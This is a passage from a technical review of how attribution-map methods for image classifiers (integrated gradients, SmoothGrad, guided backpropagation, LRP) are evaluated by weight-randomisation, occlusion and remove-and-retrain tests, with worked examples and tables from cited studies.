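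Blank pixels do not raise the signed correlation either, provided that the other scores are evenly divided between positive and negative. The zeros then fall in the middle of both rankings, where they add nothing to the covariance. If most of the non-zero scores were positive in both maps, the zeros would fall below the middle in both and raise the correlation. If all the non-zero scores were positive, keeping the signs would make no difference, and the formula for absolute scores would apply.

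The signed correlation is therefore largely free of the two effects that inflate the absolute one, so it is a good test of whether the weights affect the map at all. For the same reason, it cannot measure how much of the map simply reproduces the picture.

Ignoring signs loses more information in integrated gradients than in vanilla gradients, because the signs mean different things. In a vanilla gradient map, a dark ball and a white ball can have opposite signs, but the input multiplier can remove this ambiguity. If the baseline is grey, the white ball is brighter than the baseline and has a positive gradient, so its score is positive. The dark ball is darker than the baseline and has a negative gradient, so its score is also positive. In integrated gradients, the sign shows whether moving the pixel from its baseline value to its actual value raised or lowered the logit. Taking absolute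 values therefore gives evidence for the class and evidence against it the same colour.

Researchers still differ on whether to keep the signs when comparing maps. Zimmermann and Loho used the signed correlation to test whether the direction of the scores survived randomisation as well as their order. *Playing the Network Backward* uses absolute values because the original and randomised maps may not follow the same sign convention. By that measure, integrated gradients was among the methods whose maps changed least on ResNet-50. The input multiplier is expected to keep the maps similar, so this result is weak evidence that the method ignores the weights.

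A recent study of weather forecasting shows how well integrated gradients can perform when a test avoids most of these problems. In *GNN-VIEW*, Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues (2026) explained the forecasts of a neural network that passes information between points on a global grid. They used the average climate as the baseline. A forecast for one place depends mainly on conditions nearby, so many scores in each map are almost zero. They judged that these scores would raise the Spearman correlation "in a meaningless way", so they used the Pearson correlation, in which scores close to zero have little influence.

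They also randomised the whole network five times and compared the five random networks with one another. For forecasts during Hurricane Laura in 2020, the trained network's maps were less similar to the random networks' maps than those were to one another. The results were similar for 50 forecasts chosen at random and for the 50 with the largest errors. The spatial patterns in the maps also had almost no correlation with the input, so the multiplier did not simply reproduce the weather. Lucatelli and colleagues concluded that integrated gradients performed fairly well in this setting. Their result suggests that the findings on Inception v3 are partly specific to the pictures, the baseline and the measures, but it does not overturn them, because a grid of weather data differs from a photograph in many ways.

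### What a person would see

The strongest argument for integrated gradients is that its scores depend on the network's weights. The signed scores of trained and random networks are uncorrelated, and on MNIST even the absolute scores are no more alike than the input multiplier alone would make them. But few people read the scores, and the strongest objection is that the picture they look at instead still shows the digit or the bird when the weights are random.

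Sundararajan and Taly argued that a better display would solve part of this problem. When they showed positive and negative scores in separate colours, parts of a handwritten 8 visibly switched from one colour to the other as the network became random. The trained network's maps seemed to highlight whole strokes, while those of the random networks looked disjointed.

They also printed the sum of the scores under each map. By completeness, this sum equals the change in the logit, and it approached zero as they randomised more of the network. The usual display hides this drop because it stretches every map to the same range of colours. A small sum does not reliably indicate a random network, though. They drew the new weights from a narrow distribution, with a standard deviation of 0.01, which by itself makes the logits small. Larger random weights could have produced larger sums.

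Colour doesn't remove the outline either, as the label test showed. Someone comparing both maps would notice the different colours, but a person trying to understand a network normally has only one map and can't know which colours a correct map would have. A digit's outline in a mixture of red and blue could easily be mistaken for a subtle explanation of what counts for and against the class.

Sundararajan and Taly accepted that people look at the pictures, not the numbers, and called for more work on how viewers interpret the difference between maps from trained and randomised networks. A reviewer of the conference paper by Adebayo and colleagues asked how anyone could be confident that users would draw the right conclusions. Neither side of the exchange ran an experiment with people. A simple experiment would show viewers one map at a time, with or without signs and with or without the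 input multiplier, and count how often they could tell whether the network had been trained.

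## What a random or partly random network still shows

Integrated gradients maps still show the picture after randomisation largely because of the input multiplier. Vanilla gradient and SmoothGrad maps lack this multiplier but can also somewhat resemble the originals. Part of this resemblance may accurately reflect the new network. Randomisation leaves the architecture in place, and often many trained layers too, so the network may still respond to some of the same pixels.

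### Edges from a single random filter

Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network simple enough to solve by hand. One filter of 3 by 3 weights slides over a greyscale picture, a ReLU follows at each position, and the output is the sum of all the results:

f(x) = Σₚ ReLU(zₚ)

Here zₚ is the filter's weighted sum of the pixels around position p. An interior pixel enters nine of these sums, each time with a different filter weight. The derivative with respect to that pixel is the sum of its weights at the positions where the ReLU is on.

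The gradient at a pixel therefore depends only on the filter and on which of the nine nearby ReLUs are on. In an area of uniform brightness, every position has the same weighted sum, so the ReLUs are all on or all off and the gradient is the same throughout. At an edge, some may switch, which changes the gradient there.

A single row of pixels shows this with numbers. Suppose the brightness jumps from 1 to 5 and the filter has three weights, for the left neighbour, the pixel itself and the right neighbour. If the row continues in both directions, two arbitrary filters give:

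| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 | Pixel 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Gradient with filter (1, −3, 1) | 0 | 1 | −3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient with filter (2, 1, −1) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The first filter turns on only the ReLU at pixel 3, and the second turns on every ReLU except that one. Both maps are uniform except at pixels 2 to 4, so a viewer would see the same edge in each, but the rank correlation of their absolute values is −0.39. Two maps can therefore share an outline even when their rank correlation shows no similarity.

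Not every edge shows up. The second filter marks this edge only if the right side is more than three times as bright as the left. A filter whose weights are all positive never switches a ReLU off, so it marks no edges.

SmoothGrad and integrated gradients also produced maps like those of an edge detector on this network. Integrated gradients with a black baseline does so because dimming the picture doesn't change the sign of any weighted sum. The same ReLUs are on at every brightness between black and the full picture, so the map is the gradient multiplied by the picture. SmoothGrad weights each ReLU by the fraction of noisy copies in which it is on. That fraction still depends on the nearby pixels, so SmoothGrad softens the edges but does not remove them.

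### Deeper random networks

Adebayo and colleagues suggested that something similar might happen when convolutional layers are stacked. Random weights don't make a deep network neutral. Teney and Hartmann found in *Neural Redshift* (2024) that untrained networks strongly favour functions of a certain complexity, and that this preference depends on components such as ReLUs, skip connections and layer normalisation.

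A random convolutional network can even locate objects to some extent. Cao and Wu (2021), in *A Random CNN Sees Objects*, added up the activations at each position of a network's last convolutional layer and drew a box around the positions with above-average totals. They counted the box as correct if it overlapped sufficiently with the true one. CUB-200 is a collection of bird photographs:

| Network | Correct boxes on ImageNet | Correct boxes on CUB-200 |
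|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained | 51.9% | 44.8% |
| ResNet-50, random | 48.2% | 41.8% |
| ResNet-50, random, sigmoid instead of ReLU | 45.5% | 22.6% |
| Vision transformer, random | 40.5% | 31.9% |
| No network, box around the whole picture | 38.8% | 19.1% |

They conjecture that backgrounds usually have less texture than objects, and that ReLUs are more likely to switch off in areas without texture, especially after many layers. Two results support this. Accuracy fell when they replaced ReLU with the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that never switches off, and when they made the network shallower. Removing the skip connections did not reduce accuracy.

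On ImageNet, though, the random ResNet-50 beat a box around the whole picture by only nine percentage points, and a random VGG-16 beat that box by two. Activations are also different from attribution scores. When Cao and Wu weighted each channel by its connection to the class, the random ResNet-50 fell to 33.8%, worse than using the whole picture. The random class weights probably caused this drop, because roughly half of them are negative, so activations on the object can cancel out.

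*Playing the Network Backward* measured how much similarity remains in the attribution maps themselves. Its test replaced the weights of every convolutional and linear layer, but kept the trained normalisation layers and some trained parts of the vision transformer. Each cell gives the absolute rank correlation with the original maps, followed by the HOG correlation:

| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
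|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | 0.013, 0.009 | 0.148, 0.134 | −0.003, 0.041 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.084, 0.101 | 0.233, 0.214 | 0.010, 0.038 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.207, 0.348 | 0.277, 0.424 | 0.272, 0.362 |

The vanilla gradient kept almost nothing on VGG-16, so the edges from the one-layer network do not carry over to a deep network of this kind. Gradient shattering is a likely reason. All three methods kept more on ResNet-50, perhaps because its skip connections reduce shattering. But ResNet-50's normalisation layers also stayed trained, and this version of VGG-16 has none, so the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. Integrated gradients kept the most on every network, as expected from its input multiplier.

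*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats convincing explanations of random networks as a problem for the whole field. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which researchers using standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper recommends testing each finding against explicit alternative hypotheses. For an attribution map, one alternative is that a random network with the same architecture would produce the same map.

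### Trained layers below random ones

Cascading randomisation starts at the output, so most of its steps leave some lower layers trained. Binder and colleagues argue that these layers limit how much an accurate map can change. They split the network into two parts:

f(x) = g(u(x))

Here u stands for the trained lower layers and g for the random layers above them. If changing a pixel does not change the output of u, it cannot affect f either, whatever weights g has. An accurate map must therefore give that pixel a score of about zero both before and after randomisation.

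In the two-pixel example, h represents the trained lower layer, and w1 and w2 are the random weights above it. The vanilla gradient at (2, 0) is (0, w2), so unless w2 is zero, the black pixel always ranks first in absolute value and the absolute rank correlation is 1. These maps are all still correct, because a small change to the bright pixel has no effect on any network built on h.

Real layers seldom ignore a pixel completely, but a weaker version of the argument still applies. Suppose only the output layer is random, so that the logit is Σₖ vₖuₖ(x), where the weights vₖ are independent with mean zero and variance s². The average squared gradient over many random draws is then:

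E[(∂f/∂xᵢ)²] = s² Σₖ (∂uₖ/∂xᵢ)²

Each pixel's score has a random sign, but its typical size depends on how strongly the trained layers respond to that pixel. The same holds for SmoothGrad if one first averages the derivatives of u over the noisy copies. This could explain why the absolute SmoothGrad maps in *FedXCrop* still correlated with the originals at about 0.75 when the classifier's output layer was random.

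Binder and colleagues illustrated their argument with VGG-16. They kept the network up to layer 12, randomised everything above it five times, and made LRP maps for three photographs. Both before and after randomisation, the maps highlighted details such as the outline of a fish, the fingers holding it, a golf ball and a flagstick, and gave little importance to the surface of a lake and the grass. A map of the total activation at layer 12, which doesn't depend on the layers above, showed much of the same pattern.

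They also proved that strong activations tend to keep their influence. They considered a single unit in the first random layer and divided its inputs into a large group and a small group, with every activation in the large group at least K times every activation in the small group. The unit multiplies each input by a random weight from a normal distribution with mean zero.

Each group's total contribution is then also normally distributed with mean zero, and its variance is proportional to the sum of its squared activations. The ratio of two such totals follows a Cauchy distribution, for which the probabilities have a simple formula. If the large group's contribution is positive, the probability that the small group's contribution matches or exceeds it is at most:

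1/2 − (1/π) × arctan(K / √(n_small / n_large))

where n_small and n_large are the numbers of inputs in the two groups. With K = 5 and groups of equal size, the limit is 6.3%. It rises to 12% if the small group has four times as many inputs and to 25% if it has 25 times as many, so many weak activations can still outweigh a few strong ones. Comparing the sizes of the contributions without their signs doubles each of these figures.

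Binder and colleagues measured activations in trained ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0 networks on 1,000 ImageNet pictures to check whether the activations were uneven enough for this to matter. The resulting limits were generally low. In most layers of ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, at least 30% of the activations were zero.

The theorem concerns contributions inside the network, so it affects some attribution methods more than others. For a single ReLU unit, gradient × input and integrated gradients with a zero baseline both score each input in proportion to its weight times its activation, so they tend to give strong activations high scores. The vanilla gradient uses only the weight, so a stronger activation doesn't get a higher score. This may be another reason vanilla gradient maps change more than integrated gradients maps. However, the proof covers only one unit, and for whole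 networks Binder and colleagues rely on the similarity they observed between maps. They also note that randomising from the input upwards would remove the strong activations first.

### Skip connections

With a skip connection, a block's output is y + F(y), where y is its input and F contains its weights. Randomising those weights changes F but leaves the copied input y intact.

Binder and colleagues tested how much this matters in ResNet-34 by randomising one convolutional layer at a time, one from each of the network's four stages. They plotted all 1,000 logits before and after randomisation for three ImageNet pictures, and the logits remained clearly correlated. If the network still gives similar outputs, an accurate map should also stay similar.

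They explain this with an approximation. If the layers above the randomised block behave roughly like a weighted sum, the logit splits into two parts:

f(x) ≈ A(x, random weights) + B(x)

Suppose a network's output f is the sum of A, which passes through the randomised weights, and B, which passes through a skip connection and stays the same. The vanilla gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients are all linear, so the map of f is the map of A plus the map of B. If B's map of two pixels is (4, 1) and randomisation changes A's map from (0.5, 1) to (−1, 0.5), the full map changes from (4.5, 2) to (3, 1.5) and still ranks the first pixel above the second.

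When Binder and colleagues randomised a layer in the last stage, the part of the LRP maps that went through the weights changed strongly. It was the weaker part, so the complete maps barely changed.

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, had already shown that some residual blocks matter little individually. They deleted single layers from trained networks without retraining them. On CIFAR-10, deleting any layer of a 15-layer VGG network reduced its accuracy to chance, while deleting almost any block of a 110-layer residual network made no noticeable difference. Deleting one of the few blocks that also downsample the image had a modest effect.

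"Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks" explains the contrast by counting routes through the network. At each block, a signal can go through the weights or skip them, so 54 blocks give 2⁵⁴ routes. Deleting one block removes half of the routes, while deleting a layer of VGG removes the only route. The gradient also comes mostly from short routes. In the 110-layer network, most of it passed through only 10 to 34 layers.

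Random weights could do more damage than deletion, since they add a meaningless signal. Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, replaced the weights of one layer or block at a time with new random values. In a small fully connected network trained on MNIST, this reduced accuracy to chance whichever layer they chose. In residual networks, randomising many of the blocks caused little loss, probably because the copied input dominates their output. Randomisation did more harm on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, especially in smaller networks such as ResNet-18, where many more blocks were essential.

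Skip connections therefore weaken the test most when it randomises one block at a time. The usual cascade starts with the output layer, which no skip connection bypasses. Randomising that layer scrambles the logits immediately, so similar outputs can't explain why a map stays similar afterwards. The skip connections in earlier layers still carry trained features forward to the random layer and gradients back from it, so some of the similarity may remain for the reasons given above.

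### Pictures with a single object

The remaining explanation concerns the test pictures. Yona and Greenfeld object that on MNIST, highlighting the digit may be right for both the trained and the randomised network. They suspect the same problem affects ImageNet, where many photographs show one centred object.

They put the argument in causal terms. The task, such as recognising digits, determines both what the trained network learns and which pictures the tester uses. They regard the task as a confounder, a common cause that can distort the apparent effect of the network on the map. Their correction averages over different tasks in which the same picture could occur:

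Effect at x = Σₜ P(t | x) × [S(x; network trained on task t) − S(x; random network)]

S is the attribution map, and P(t | x) is the probability that picture x came from task t. The original test covers only one task. If the maps from the trained and randomised networks are similar on that task, the method's maps may still depend on the network's weights on another task.

"Confounder" is perhaps too strong. The tester chooses the picture and then swaps the network, so for that picture the comparison isolates the effect of the swap. But the result may not hold for other tasks, and that possibility is enough to support their main point.

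The first new task was to tell whole MNIST digits from digits with the bottom half deleted. Each picture had a 50% chance of losing its bottom half, and the network learned to classify them perfectly. Suppose a tester considers this task and ordinary digit recognition equally likely. A given whole digit is then twice as likely to come from ordinary recognition, where every digit is whole, so ordinary recognition gets a weight of 2/3 and the new task gets 1/3. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the original test, gave nearly the same map of a whole digit for an ordinary digit classifier as for a random network, but a clearly different map of the same digit for the half-digit classifier.

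In an experiment with shapes added to digits, guided backpropagation and vanilla gradient maps both highlighted the shape or the digit, whichever the network had to classify. With both methods, the trained networks' maps looked different from those of a random network.

For photographs, Yona and Greenfeld joined pairs of small ImageNet pictures. One picture came from a group of five classes that included espresso and bananas, and the other from a group that included baboons and payphones. The position of each picture was random, and the correct label was always the class of the one from the first group. They trained a ResNet-18 on these pairs to about 77% accuracy. In their example, the maps for this network highlighted the espresso and left out the other picture. Maps for a random ResNet-18 highlighted both, as did maps for a network trained on ordinary ImageNet pictures but not on the pairs.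 Again, the vanilla gradient and guided backpropagation gave similar results.

Guided backpropagation can therefore depend on what a network has learned, although its failure in 2018 seemed to imply otherwise. Yona and Greenfeld go too far in concluding that the test gives no reason to prefer the vanilla gradient to guided backpropagation, since they judged the maps by eye and chose tasks in which a random network should give a very different map from a trained one. Guided backpropagation still could not reveal that an ordinary digit classifier had lost all its trained weights. A map may be correct for both the trained and the randomised network and still not help a developer tell them apart.

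The choice of pictures also cannot fully explain why maps stay similar after randomisation. If some pictures had the same correct map for both the trained and the randomised network, their maps should stay similar under any method. *Playing the Network Backward* compared the vanilla gradient with a form of LRP on 565 photographs in partly randomised networks. The photographs whose maps stayed similar under one method were mostly not those whose maps stayed similar under the other, with correlations between −0.10 and 0.30.

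Of the three methods, Yona and Greenfeld tested only the vanilla gradient, which had already passed in 2018. Their results confirm that the vanilla gradient responds to the task, but they don't show whether SmoothGrad or integrated gradients would. The crop-disease test of SmoothGrad has the weakness they describe, because its images show single leaves on plain backgrounds. A better test would use images of two leaves, with only one determining the label.

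The paired photographs would be an especially informative test of integrated gradients. The input multiplier affects both pictures equally, so if the irrelevant one faded from the map after training, the network's gradients would have to be responsible. The half-digit task would suit the method less well because, with a black baseline, the deleted half always scores zero, even though its blackness is the evidence that half of the digit is missing.

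## Why noisy maps score well and occlusion tests disagree

A map can reasonably stay similar after randomisation if the new network still responds to some of the same pixels, and it can change merely because it is noisy. Binder and colleagues investigated this after comparing randomisation tests with occlusion tests, which hide the highest-scored parts of a picture and measure how far the trained network's output falls. Guided backpropagation did badly under randomisation and well under occlusion, while the vanilla gradient and integrated gradients did the reverse.

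### The score of pure noise

SSIM is the product of two factors. The first compares the average scores of a patch in the trained network's map A and the randomised network's map B. The second contains the covariance σ_AB:

second factor = (2σ_AB + C₂)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

Binder and colleagues looked for the kind of map that minimises this score. They proved that if the average scores μ_A and μ_B are fixed and the covariance σ_AB is not negative, the expected size of the SSIM is smallest when the covariance is zero. Zero covariance means that the scores in the two patches do not rise and fall together.

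The proof is short. The covariance appears only in the numerator of the second factor, so setting it to zero minimises that factor, leaving C₂/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂). The first factor is never larger than 1, because 2|μ_A μ_B| never exceeds μ_A² + μ_B². The minimum is therefore at most:

C₂ / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

For maps with scores between 0 and 1, the usual value of C₂ is 0.0009. If both patches have a variance of 0.05, the limit is 0.0009/0.1009, or about 0.009, whereas identical maps would score 1. A program that ignored the network and the picture and output new random numbers each time would therefore get an almost perfect result on the randomisation test.

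If the covariance could be negative, a slightly negative value would bring the SSIM to exactly zero, but noise would still come very close.

Other measures have the same problem. Binder and colleagues prove a similar result for rank correlation. They also consider the mean squared difference between maps, after dividing each map by the square root of its second moment. For two unrelated maps with averages near zero, this difference is about 1 + 1 = 2, the largest value possible without negative covariance. In their experiments, the vanilla gradient and integrated gradients came close to 2.

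Noise can hide a map's lack of sensitivity to the weights. Suppose a map is the sum of a pattern that does not depend on the weights and noise that is unrelated between the trained and randomised networks. The correlation between the two networks' maps is then the pattern's share of the total variance. If the noise has four times the variance of the pattern, the correlation is 1/5, or 0.2. If smoothing cuts the variance of the noise to a tenth, the correlation rises to 1/1.4, or about 0.71. The smoother method looks far less sensitive to the weights, although the pattern is the same in both cases.

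### How noise affects the three methods

Binder and colleagues expect the vanilla gradient to benefit most from this effect, because gradient shattering makes the gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise. SmoothGrad and integrated gradients should benefit less, since both average many gradients.

The results on VGG-16 in *Playing the Network Backward* fit this prediction. The vanilla gradient had the lowest rank correlation after randomisation and integrated gradients the highest, with SmoothGrad in between. But the input multiplier also raises the correlation for integrated gradients, so only the comparison between the vanilla gradient and SmoothGrad is direct evidence about the effect of noise.

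The word "noise" can be misleading here, because the vanilla gradient involves no random numbers. The same network and picture always give the same map, so if the map changes after randomisation, the new weights must have caused the change. But a large change may come mostly from rapid fluctuations that give little information about which parts of the picture matter.

SmoothGrad adds random noise to copies of the input, so two runs on the same trained network give slightly different maps. With few copies, this alone could lower its similarity score. One could check for this by running SmoothGrad twice on the trained network and using the similarity between those two maps as the reference instead of 1.

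Very smooth maps can have the opposite problem. RISE is a method that hides random parts of the picture and records the output. In the test by Angelakis, its maps from before and after full randomisation had a cosine similarity of 0.999, although their rank correlation was close to zero.

### Guided backpropagation under occlusion

For their occlusion test, Binder and colleagues used the first 1,000 pictures of the ImageNet validation set and three trained networks: ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0. The procedure for each picture was:

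1. Make a blurred copy of the picture.
2. Compute the attribution map and find the 30 square regions with the highest average scores.
3. Replace these regions one after another, starting with the highest-scoring, with the same regions of the blurred copy.
4. Record how far the network's predicted probability falls.

The regions were 8 or 15 pixels wide, so 30 of them cover at most 4% or 13% of a 224 by 224 pixel picture, respectively. A map does well if the probability falls quickly, because its highest scores then mark regions that the network depends on.

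Guided backpropagation and several forms of LRP clearly outperformed the vanilla gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients. In the randomisation test on the same networks, guided backpropagation did worse than all three gradient methods. The comparison did not include SmoothGrad.

*Playing the Network Backward* contains a similar disagreement on a newer network, ViT-B/16. Its occlusion test, called pixel flipping, changes pixels in order of their scores and measures the area under the curve of the network's output. The table gives this area for the first 20% of changes, averaged over 565 photographs, beside the absolute rank correlation after randomisation. Lower is better in both columns, if one reads the randomisation test as a ranking:

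| Method | Rank correlation after randomisation | Pixel flipping |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | −0.003 | 8.08 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.010 | 7.02 |
| A form of LRP | 0.454 | 6.97 |

The vanilla gradient had the worst pixel-flipping score in the main comparison. SmoothGrad scored much better, although the two had nearly the same results under randomisation. The form of LRP whose maps changed least under randomisation did about as well as SmoothGrad on pixel-flipping.

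These results are compatible because the tests measure different things. Occlusion tests measure whether the map finds regions that affect the trained network's output, while randomisation tests check whether the map would be different for another network. Guided backpropagation can do well on occlusion and badly on randomisation if it mostly traces edges, since the edges in a photograph often belong to the object the network recognises. Its maps would then mark useful regions without showing anything specific to this network.

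The blurred patches may also have helped guided backpropagation. Blurring removes edges and texture but barely changes a plain area such as a clear sky. A map that highlights edges will therefore tend to give the highest values to the regions that blurring changes most. An edge detector would have been a useful control.

Binder and colleagues acknowledge a more general weakness of occlusion tests, that hiding patches can lower the output just by making the picture unnatural. The result also depends on what replaces the hidden patches. In the two-pixel example, the picture is (2, 0) and a complete blur gives (1, 1). Replacing the bright pixel with black lowers the logit from 1 to 0, but replacing it with its blurred value leaves the logit at 1, because h is flat between 1 and 2.

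### Removing pixels and retraining

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, first released in 2018, Hooker and colleagues tried to solve the problem of unnatural pictures by training new networks on them. Their procedure, remove and retrain (ROAR), replaces the highest-scored pixels in every training and test picture with the average colour, then trains a network from scratch on the altered pictures. Since the new network has seen such pictures in training, a fall in its test accuracy should mean the removed pixels contained information about the class.

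When Hooker and colleagues removed a random 90% of the pixels from ImageNet pictures, the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A network retrained on the altered pictures reached 63.5%. Most of the drop without retraining therefore came from the altered pictures being unlike those the original network was trained on.

The full experiment covered 18 ways of scoring pixels and three collections of photographs, with five training runs for each setting. The table gives the accuracy on Birdsnap (bird species) and Food 101 (dishes) after removing the 90% of pixels with the highest scores. Lower accuracy counts as better:

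| How pixels were ranked | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|
| No pixels removed | 66.7% | 84.5% |
| Random | 38.1% | 68.4% |
| Sobel filter, an edge detector | 44.3% | 69.6% |
| Vanilla gradient | 56.1% | 78.4% |
| Integrated gradients | 60.3% | 80.9% |
| Guided backpropagation | 59.8% | 75.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 65.0% | 83.1% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 12.4% | 8.3% |

In the removal test, the vanilla gradient, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad all did worse than both random choice and the edge detector. SmoothGrad-Squared did far better than any of these. So a method can depend on the weights, as the vanilla gradient does, and still do worse than an edge detector in such a test.

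The maps contained some information despite the poor results. Hooker and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, keeping only the highest-scored pixels. On Birdsnap, a network trained on the top 10% according to SmoothGrad reached 64.6% accuracy. A network trained on the bottom 10%, which is what remains after removing the top 90%, reached 65.0%. With a random 10%, accuracy was only about 38%, so the pixels at both ends of SmoothGrad's ranking were much more informative than random ones.

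The signs of the scores probably explain much of this. If the ranking runs from the most positive score to the most negative, pixels with a strong negative influence come last and survive the removal. Squaring the scores moves them to the top. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores of a single map, without averaging over noisy copies, the vanilla gradient and integrated gradients became slightly better than random. They conclude that the size of a score may indicate importance better than its sign does. The pattern of removed pixels may also help the new network by revealing the shape of the object.

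Squaring alone does not explain the large advantage of SmoothGrad-Squared. Hooker and colleagues noticed that the method tended to remove whole objects, while the weaker methods removed pixels scattered across the picture. They left explaining its success to future work.

### Blurry maps and retraining

Later work suggests that the shape of the removed area affects the score even when the network plays no part in choosing that area. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) removed half the pixels from bird photographs in two random ways and retrained a network after each. Accuracy was 71.0% when they removed pixels one by one, but only 28.2% when they removed a single rectangle. A large rectangle can hide the whole bird, whereas scattered missing pixels are easy to fill in from their neighbours.

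Slightly blurring an attribution map before ranking its pixels cannot add information about the network, because the blur uses only the finished map. Yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons across three image datasets, nine kinds of map and three levels of pixel removal. It also improved the result in 78 of 81 comparisons with ROAD, a variant designed to correct other faults in ROAR.

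Song and colleagues also give a proof that uses two-pixel images. Each pixel is black or white at random, and the class depends only on the first. One set of maps highlights the first pixel half the time and the second pixel otherwise, depending on which pixel a model supposedly relies on. Replacing these maps with a single map that highlights the first pixel discards all information about the model. It also improves the ROAR score, because ROAR then removes the only informative pixel from every image.

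Noise therefore has opposite effects in the two kinds of test. It makes maps less similar after randomisation, which looks like greater sensitivity to the weights. In ROAR, it scatters the removed pixels, which makes the map look less accurate. The tests could disagree about a noisy method for this reason alone. But smoothness does not guarantee a good ROAR score, since ordinary SmoothGrad did worse than the vanilla gradient. Song and colleagues advise against ranking methods by ROAR alone and recommend also reporting how much each map varies between neighbouring pixels.

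### What replaces the hidden pixels

Occlusion tests without retraining remain common because they need much less compute, but their rankings depend on what replaces the hidden pixels. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) tested more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50 with over 2,000 ImageNet images, replacing the hidden pixels with black, average colours, several kinds of noise, shuffled pixels and other substitutes. The ranking of the methods changed considerably with the substitute, both on the ResNet-50 and on a vision transformer.

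Even a linear model shows the problem. Suppose the weights are (1, 3) and the picture is (4, 1), so the logit is 4 + 3 = 7. The vanilla gradient and SmoothGrad both give (1, 3), while integrated gradients with a black baseline gives (4, 3):

| Change to one pixel | Logit if pixel 1 changes | Logit if pixel 2 changes | Methods that rank the more damaging change first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace it with black | 3 | 4 | Integrated gradients |
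| Darken it by 0.5 | 6.5 | 5.5 | Vanilla gradient, SmoothGrad |

Picard and colleagues prove that filling with zero makes integrated gradients and gradient × input optimal for a linear model, which generalises the first row. They also state that adding random noise between 0 and 1 makes the vanilla gradient and SmoothGrad optimal. This second claim needs correcting, because such noise brightens pixels on average and so raises the logit wherever the weight is positive. The claim holds for noise that darkens pixels, as in the second row. Either way, the choice of fill partly determines which method scores best.

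The fill used in an occlusion test should remove information without making the picture look strange, but the usual fills do better on one aim only by doing worse on the other. Filling the gaps with a generative model does not solve this. If a classifier recognises a husky by the snow behind it, a generative model used to replace the snow will probably paint more snow, and the classifier's output will hardly fall. One proposal is to search for an image that brings the activity in the network's second-to-last layer close to zero and use it as the fill. This gave a better compromise, but every network needs its own fill.

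Some tests can fail to distinguish real attribution methods from a random choice of pixels. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) reports this failure for a test that checks whether deleting the relevant pixels lowers the prediction. It also reports that another test, which crops the picture to the smallest rectangle containing the top-ranked pixels, made the distinction clearly only on a vision transformer.

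### Pass or fail

Binder and colleagues accept the randomisation test's principle that changing the parameters should change the network and therefore the explanation. But they argue that how much the explanation changes also depends on noise and on what the randomised network still has in common with the original, such as strong activations in its trained layers. They would therefore use the test only as pass or fail, not to rank the methods that pass.

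They also question whether top-down randomisation measures anything of practical use, since nobody deploys a network whose upper layers are random. This argument is less convincing, because debugging requires a map that depends on what the network learned, and an occlusion test on a single trained network doesn't check that. Guided backpropagation's good occlusion results therefore do not show that it is suitable for debugging.

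The argument against ranking is stronger and does not depend on the occlusion results, because the effect of noise follows from the formulas for the similarity measures. On VGG-16, for example, little of the original ranking survived with either the vanilla gradient or SmoothGrad, and SmoothGrad's slightly higher correlation may only reflect its smoother maps.

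## Revised randomisation tests

The original model parameter randomisation test (MPRT) leaves the lower layers trained for most of the cascade, gives noisy maps better scores, and has no baseline for how similar two maps would be without any learned weights. *Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2023) proposed Smooth MPRT and Efficient MPRT to address the first two problems. The vanilla gradient and SmoothGrad look less sensitive to the weights in Smooth MPRT than in the original test, and guided backpropagation ranks above both in Efficient MPRT. Other researchers have addressed the third problem by comparing a trained network with several random ones.

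### Randomising from the bottom up

Binder and colleagues suggested starting the cascade at the input. The strong activations that survive top-down randomisation come from the trained early layers, so randomising those layers first should remove these activations.

Hedström and colleagues compared the two randomisation orders on VGG-16 and ResNet-18, using SSIM. For every attribution method, SSIM fell faster when randomisation started at the input, and the differences between methods shrank. Guided backpropagation, which had seemed almost unaffected by top-down randomisation, responded more clearly to this order. The ranking of the methods changed only slightly.

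They also looked at LRP scores for units inside the network, after randomising only the first or only the last layer. Randomising the first layer changed the explanations of both an intermediate layer and the output. Randomising the last layer changed only the explanation of the output, and changed it less than randomising the first layer did. Part of this result is true by definition, because the output of an intermediate layer cannot depend on the layers above it.

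The order affects only the steps before the network is fully random. The faster fall for guided backpropagation therefore suggests that its maps depend on the early layers, so they would not help a developer looking for a fault in the last ones. Adebayo and colleagues found little change in these maps whichever single layer they randomised, so the result may also depend on the network or on how the maps are scaled. Hedström and colleagues say bottom-up randomisation needs more testing.

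Binder and colleagues sketched two other corrections. One would measure change only at the pixels the network responds to. The other would leave out the part of the map that passes through skip connections. They concede that such corrections are hard to define formally or must be tailored to each architecture.

### Smooth MPRT

Smooth MPRT reduces the noise in the maps before comparing them. The tester makes N noisy copies of the picture, computes a map of each copy with the trained network, and averages the maps. The tester then does the same with the randomised network and compares the two averages:

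q = ρ((1/N) Σₖ eₖ, (1/N) Σₖ êₖ)

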